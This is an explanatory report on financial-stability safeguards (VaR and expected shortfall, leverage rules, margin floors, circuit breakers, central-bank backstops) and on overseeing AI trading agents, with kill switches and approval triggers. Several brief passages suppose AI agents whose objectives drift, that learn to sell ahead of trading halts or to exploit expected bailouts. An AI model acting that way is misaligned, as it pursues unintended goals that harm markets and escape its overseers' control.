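Hall also wanted trading agents to have human oversight, a kill switch, and stop-loss limits that managers monitor closely. Loss limits protect the firm and its lenders, but he acknowledged that similar limits can make many firms sell at the same time. A simpler safeguard, which he understood to be current practice, is to use deep learning only to find trading signals and let more predictable programs do the trading. The firm may give up some profit, but it can calculate in advance much of what the programs will do when the market falls.

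### What expected shortfall would change

Replacing VaR with expected shortfall removes one fault from the objective. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, decided to replace 99% VaR in its rules for trading desks with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The two measures are almost the same when returns follow the bell curve. A portfolio with a standard deviation of £1m a day would then have a VaR of £2.33m and an expected shortfall of £2.34m.

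The two measures differ most for positions with rare, very large losses. The earlier example, a position that loses £100m with a probability of 0.9%, has a VaR of zero but an expected shortfall of about £35m under the new standard. An optimizer could no longer add such positions without using up its risk limit.

Expected shortfall does little to reduce forced selling, though. Like VaR, it grows in proportion to volatility, so a limit based on either measure requires a firm to halve its position when measured volatility doubles. It is also harder to test, because it depends on the size of the few worst losses, while a firm can test VaR by counting how often losses exceed it.

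Canada and Japan have applied the new standard since 2024. The EU and Britain have postponed it to 2027 or later.

### How strongly should a limit respond to volatility?

A regulator could instead weaken the link between volatility and permitted leverage. Aymanns and colleagues compared such rules in their leverage-cycle simulations. Leaving out a small constant, their rule is

permitted leverage = α × σ^(2b)

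where σ is measured volatility, α sets the general level of leverage, and b determines how strongly the limit responds. A b of −0.5 gives the VaR rule, and a b of zero gives a fixed leverage target.

The next table applies the formula to a firm with £100m of assets and a leverage of 10. Volatility, measured over the period the limit covers, doubles from 4.2% to 8.4% before the firm has lost any money. The last column gives the chance that the firm then loses all its capital in one such period, if returns follow a bell curve and its own sales do not affect the price.

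| Rule | Permitted leverage | Assets to sell | Chance of losing all capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR rule, b = −0.5 | 5.0 | £50m | about 1% |
| Weaker response, b = −0.2 | 7.6 | £24m | about 6% |
| Fixed leverage, b = 0 | 10.0 | none | about 12% |

A looser limit in a crisis therefore reduces forced sales but raises the risk that the firm fails. The table understates the risk of the VaR rule for a large firm, whose own sales move the price. If each £1m of sales lowers the price by 0.05%, selling £50m lowers it by 2.5%. The firm loses nearly a fifth of its capital and then has to sell more.

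The best value of b, judged by the bank's worst losses, depends on how much of the market the leveraged investors own. The "bank" represents all investors with similar limits, including those outside banking. Average leverage was about 5.8 in every case. When the bank owned a negligible share of the risky asset and outside shocks were strong, the best b was −0.5. When it owned 10% and outside shocks were weaker, the best b was about −0.2. When it owned 27%, with the same outside shocks as in the 10% case, the best b was close to zero. The last two cases are better evidence of the effect of the bank's share, because the first also differs in the strength of outside shocks.

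Letting firms borrow more when volatility rises, so that they buy in a crisis, was also dangerous in the model. Their buying raised prices and volatility together, which permitted more borrowing and more buying. Once leverage was too high, the market usually went straight from stability to complete breakdown, without the cycles that occur under a VaR rule. Aymanns and Farmer had similarly found that such policies stabilize the market only under certain conditions. Fixed leverage caps worked well if they were low enough.

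The average level of leverage may matter more than the formula used to set it. Without random shocks, the market in the model became unstable at the same leverage for every value of b. Random shocks lowered that threshold considerably for rules close to the VaR rule. This is an argument against those rules, but it doesn't justify high fixed leverage.

*Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (2013) adds that volatility-based limits can keep potential buyers from buying. When volatility rises and the first investors have to sell, those who would normally buy from them lose access to credit at the same time, which can make the crash bigger.

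Slower adjustment may be easier to introduce than a new formula. Aymanns and colleagues tested a version in which the bank could increase and reduce its leverage at different speeds, and the market became more stable as they slowed the reductions. A regulator could, for instance, give firms several weeks to return to a limit. But their lenders might not wait that long, and an insolvent firm could lose more of its creditors' money in the meantime.

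All these results come from simulations of fixed rules with one risky asset. To apply them, a regulator would need to know how much of a market's volatility comes from the firms themselves, which Aymanns and colleagues consider hard to determine in practice. They suggest monitoring leveraged investors' market power instead.

### Capital that firms build before a crisis

Bank capital rules already contain some protection against limits that loosen in calm periods. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee required banks to calculate a second VaR for their trading positions, using prices from a year of severe stress. Suppose a trading desk has an ordinary VaR of £2m and a stressed VaR of £6m, and its capital requirement is proportional to their sum. If market volatility doubles, the ordinary VaR rises to £4m but the stressed VaR stays at £6m, so the requirement rises by 25%, instead of the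 100% it would rise if it were based on ordinary VaR alone.

The expected-shortfall standard goes further by basing the main calculation on a period of stress. A bank then needs more capital in quiet years, which reduces its profits and may make it less willing to hold securities for customers. The protection also depends on the period chosen, and no recent stress in gilt prices would have prepared a bank for September 2022.

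Authorities use their judgment to set the countercyclical capital buffer. They raise it when credit is growing quickly, normally to no more than 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and release it when losses occur. The countercyclical rules in the simulations respond to measured volatility instead.

Suppose a bank has £100bn of risk-weighted assets and must hold capital equal to 10% of them, including a 2% buffer. If it holds exactly the required £10bn and loses £2bn, it has £8bn left and would have to cut its risk-weighted assets to £80bn. If the authorities release the buffer, the requirement drops to 8% and the bank doesn't have to cut its assets, but it has less capital to protect its creditors from the next loss.

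Spain provides some evidence that capital built in advance supports lending. From 2000, it required banks to set aside extra provisions in good years, which they could use in bad ones. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) found that in the crisis, companies whose banks had larger provisions received more credit and kept more of their workers. The study is about loans to companies, so it only indirectly supports the idea that buffers reduce forced sales of securities.

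In March 2020 the Bank of England cut banks' capital buffer rate from 1% to zero. Such a cut lets banks keep lending or buying but can't make them, and a bank that expects worse losses may prefer to keep the capital. Bank buffers also don't directly help hedge funds and pension funds, whose sales mattered most in the gilt market.

### A margin floor in a calm and a crisis

Margin requirements are often the main constraint on these investors. The EU's technical standards for clearing houses, which took effect in 2013, require a clearing house to use at least one of three methods to make margin less procyclical. It can add a buffer of at least 25% to its margins and let that buffer run down when requirements rise sharply. It can give stressed prices a weight of at least 25% in its calculation. Or it can keep margin from falling below the level implied by volatility over the past ten years.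 The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, proposed more detailed requirements for these methods in 2023.

Suppose a futures contract covers £100,000 of shares, and the clearing house sets its margin at four times daily volatility. Volatility is 0.5% in a calm market, 1% in moderate stress and 3% in a crisis, and its ten-year average is 1%. The table simplifies the stressed method by giving the crisis margin a weight of 25%.

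| Method | Calm | Moderate stress | Crisis | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | £2,000 | £4,000 | £12,000 | £10,000 |
| 25% buffer | £2,500 | £4,000 | £12,000 | £9,500 |
| 25% weight on stressed prices | £4,500 | £6,000 | £12,000 | £7,500 |
| Ten-year floor | £4,000 | £4,000 | £12,000 | £8,000 |

With the floor, moderate stress does not increase margin. In the crisis, the holder of each contract still has to provide £8,000, only a fifth less than without the floor.

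The floor reduces forced selling mainly by limiting how many contracts investors can buy when markets are calm. A trader with £1m of capital could hold 500 contracts at a margin of £2,000 each, but only 250 at the £4,000 floor. If the margin rises to £12,000 in a crisis, the same capital supports 83 contracts. Ignoring losses on the contracts themselves, the trader would have to sell 417 contracts without the floor and 167 with it, a reduction of 60%.

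The drawback is that every investor has to post twice as much collateral for each contract in quiet years, including cautious investors who would never have been forced to sell. Some may move to uncleared contracts or to a clearing house with lower margins. A clearing house that competes for business also has a reason to choose the mildest permitted version, which in this example is the buffer.

These tools did not prevent large margin calls when markets fell in March 2020. *Review of margining practices* (2022), a report by international banking and securities regulators, found that initial margin requirements at clearing houses around the world rose by about $300bn that month. The EU rules did not cover all of those clearing houses, so this is weak evidence about how well the rules work. Keeping margin low would also have left the clearing houses less protected if a member had defaulted.

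### Paying or obliging traders to keep quoting

Some market rules address liquidity directly. After the Flash Crash of 2010, American regulators banned quotes so far from the market price that nobody expected to trade on them. For most large shares during the main part of the trading day, a market maker's bid must now be within 8% of the best bid in the market. This should prevent most trades at a penny, but a market maker can comply by bidding $92 when others bid $100, and it can lower its bid as the market falls.

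EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms whose algorithms make markets to sign an agreement with the exchange and to offer both buying and selling prices for at least half of the trading day. On an exchange open for eight and a half hours, a firm could be absent for over four hours and still comply, whereas the most dangerous part of the Flash Crash lasted less than half an hour. The duty also lapses in exceptional circumstances, including volatility extreme enough to halt trading in most of an exchange's securities.

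Regulators have a reason to allow such exceptions. A firm that had to keep buying through a crash could become insolvent, and a firm that knew this in advance might decline to become a market maker.

There is good evidence that even mild market-making duties can help on other days. *Designated Market Makers Still Matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) studies two technical failures in July 2015, each of which stopped trading on one American exchange while the others stayed open. Liquidity fell across the whole market when the failure removed market makers with formal obligations, but did not change when it removed only voluntary ones. Because the failures had nothing to do with market conditions, this evidence is more convincing than comparing shares with and without designated market makers. It doesn't show how these firms would behave in a crash.

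Exchanges can also pay for liquidity. Many give traders a rebate when someone trades against their waiting orders. In Avellaneda and Stoikov's inventory model, a rebate on purchases raises the market maker's bid by the same amount. In the earlier example, doubling volatility lowered the bid of a market maker with one lot of shares by 45p, so restoring the bid would take a rebate of 45p a share. With five lots, it would take £1.65. American exchanges have typically paid about 0.3 cents a share or less.

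Ordinary rebates are therefore far too small to keep such a market maker buying in a crash. An exchange could pay more under stress and recover the cost from fees in calm markets, but the rebate would have to grow with the market maker's inventory. A larger rebate would also attract firms that buy only to collect it and sell again at once. In Aldridge's model, payments can induce liquidity providers to trade against a herd, but the model doesn't include these problems.

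### Stopping the market

A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price movement, to give traders time to check their information and buyers time to arrive. American exchanges halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, halt it again at 13%, and close it for the day at 20%.

The prospect of a trading halt can also make traders sell sooner. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modelled traders who would normally spread their sales over time. If they fear a halt will stop them from finishing, they sell earlier, which can increase volatility and make a halt more likely.

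Suppose a market has fallen by 5.5%, and a fall of 7% will close it for the day. A fund needs to sell £20m of shares by the evening, and each £1m sold lowers the price by 0.1%. If it sells £10m now and £10m later, the first sale takes the fall to 6.5% and the market stays open, which gives buyers some time to arrive. If it sells everything now because it fears a halt, the fall reaches 7.5% and the market closes. Economists call this rush to sell before a halt a magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived a similar effect in a model of a whole market. Traders in the model anticipated that a halt would prevent them from sharing risk, and the mere existence of the circuit breaker lowered prices and made them more volatile.

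China seems to have experienced a magnet effect in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the circuit breaker's first day in operation, the index reached the 5% limit shortly after 1 p.m. and the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute halt. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening. The securities regulator said the circuit breaker had not been the main cause of the falls but had a certain magnet effect.

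Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But the design of the trading halts made a rush more likely, because the second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt could expect to have very little time to do so.

The American limits are further apart. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell to the 7% limit on four days but never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped design the system, so they were not neutral judges. Still, the contrast with China suggests that the distance between limits and the length of the halt matter a great deal.

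Halts in individual securities can also let the price of an exchange-traded fund move away from the value of the shares it holds. Traders normally keep the two close by buying one and selling the other. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Traders struggled to keep prices in line when either a fund or its shares might stop trading, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

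A learning agent trained in a simulator with circuit breakers could discover the same incentive to sell before a halt. This is a reason to include circuit breakers in training and to examine what the agent learns from them.

### Central banks as buyers and lenders

A central bank can buy or lend when every leveraged investor is selling, because it faces no margin calls in its own currency. The Bank of England's gilt purchases in 2022 appear to have stopped a spiral of forced sales while the volume sold was still much lower than expected.

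Firms that expect help may also take more risk beforehand. Suppose a fund borrows as much as it can while still surviving the worst price fall it expects. If that fall is 10%, it keeps its leverage just below 10. If it believes the central bank will stop any fall at 5%, it can raise its leverage to nearly 20. If the central bank then acts late and prices fall by 6%, the fund fails, although it would have survived at its old leverage.

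Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, showed that such risk-taking can be a strategic complement, meaning that each bank has more reason to take a risk when others take it too. This is because the authorities can let a single bank fail but have little choice except to help when most banks have taken the same risk. A profit-seeking agent could learn this from market history even if no one told it about rescues.

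Lending may create less of this incentive than buying, because the borrower keeps the risk of further price falls. In January 2025 the Bank of England opened applications for a facility that lets it lend cash to insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds against gilts when the gilt market is under severe strain. A fund that needs cash for a margin call can then borrow it instead of selling. But a loan does not reduce a fund's leverage, so a fund that has breached its leverage cap still has to raise new capital or sell.

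The authorities can also ask funds to protect themselves against shocks in return for emergency support. In 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called for liability-driven investment (LDI) funds to hold enough capital to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. This lowers a pension scheme's return in ordinary years but reduces its reliance on the Bank.

### Testing algorithms before and after deployment

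EU rules in force since 2018 require firms to test trading algorithms before using them and after any substantial change. The algorithms must keep working under stressed conditions and must not contribute to disorderly trading. Each firm must also have a kill function that can cancel all its unfilled orders at once, and must check every year that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.

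The volume test checks whether a system will keep running when markets are busy, but not whether it will be buying or selling. A volatility-target program could pass the test and then sell half its shares, as it was designed to.

Hall's proposals for stress tests would fill some of this gap. He wanted firms to test how an agent reacts to events as well as whether the firm stays solvent, and to look for hidden incentives to make shocks worse. A tester could simulate price falls of 3%, 10% and 20%, at different speeds and with different starting portfolios, and record the agent's net demand each time. Because a neural network may react very differently to two almost identical situations, Hall also wanted adversarial tests, in which another program searches for the price movements that produce the worst behaviour. He thought firms would have to repeat the tests for as long as they used the agent.

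### Objectives that drift and switches that stop everyone

The Bank of England has begun to consider market-wide measures. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden said that the danger of agents reacting alike would be greater if their objectives drifted from the original goals or from the aims of public policy. She thought regulators now had to ask whether the system could observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm could use its models well.

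Breeden named several questions for the Bank to explore through simulations, including those of Project Logos. One is whether agents' objective functions could include the aims of public policy. The penalty on selling into thin markets would be one way to do this, though it would again be hard to get competing firms to accept a lower profit. Another question is whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Neither measure is in force.

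The effect of a market-wide switch would depend on which systems it stopped. Stopping agents that were selling £100m an hour more than they bought would remove that net selling, but stopping market makers that were buying £100m an hour more than they sold would remove the buyers. The switch might also leave firms with positions that their agents had been about to hedge. To stop only AI, someone would have to identify the AI orders within seconds. A switch that stopped everybody would amount to a circuit breaker and could cause the same rush to sell.

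Another difficulty is that much of the selling in past crises came from programs that were working correctly, so a switch that responds only to "faulty" programs would not have stopped it.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) contains 12 practices for firms that use AI, on matters such as board oversight, model choice, data, performance testing, human oversight and outside suppliers. For example, if a model is hard to explain, a firm should consider a more explainable one or add other controls. The FSB describes the practices as a menu, not an international standard, and its decisions are not legally binding.

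The FSB published the final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on AI agents, in part because more institutions wanted to use them. The FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions can change when they receive new tools or prompts. A test of how an agent trades in a falling market may therefore be out of date once the agent's prompt changes.

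The draft practices are far from binding market rules. In response to the draft, GFMA (2026), an association of financial firms, argued against turning them into prescriptive requirements. The law firm Orrick notes in *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of the most advanced models.

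The practices mainly concern how a firm manages its own AI, and a well-managed firm can still sell at the same time as all the others. Approval triggers might help if firms tied them to the size of a sale. If an agent needed permission to sell more than £20m of shares in an hour, for example, the wait would slow the firm's selling, and slower selling made markets more stable in simulations by Aymanns and colleagues. The wait would also give a manager the chance to ask whether a risk limit still made sense that day. But a fund with a margin call due within the hour might not be able to wait, and a market maker that needs a person's approval before it changes a quote will probably stop quoting.
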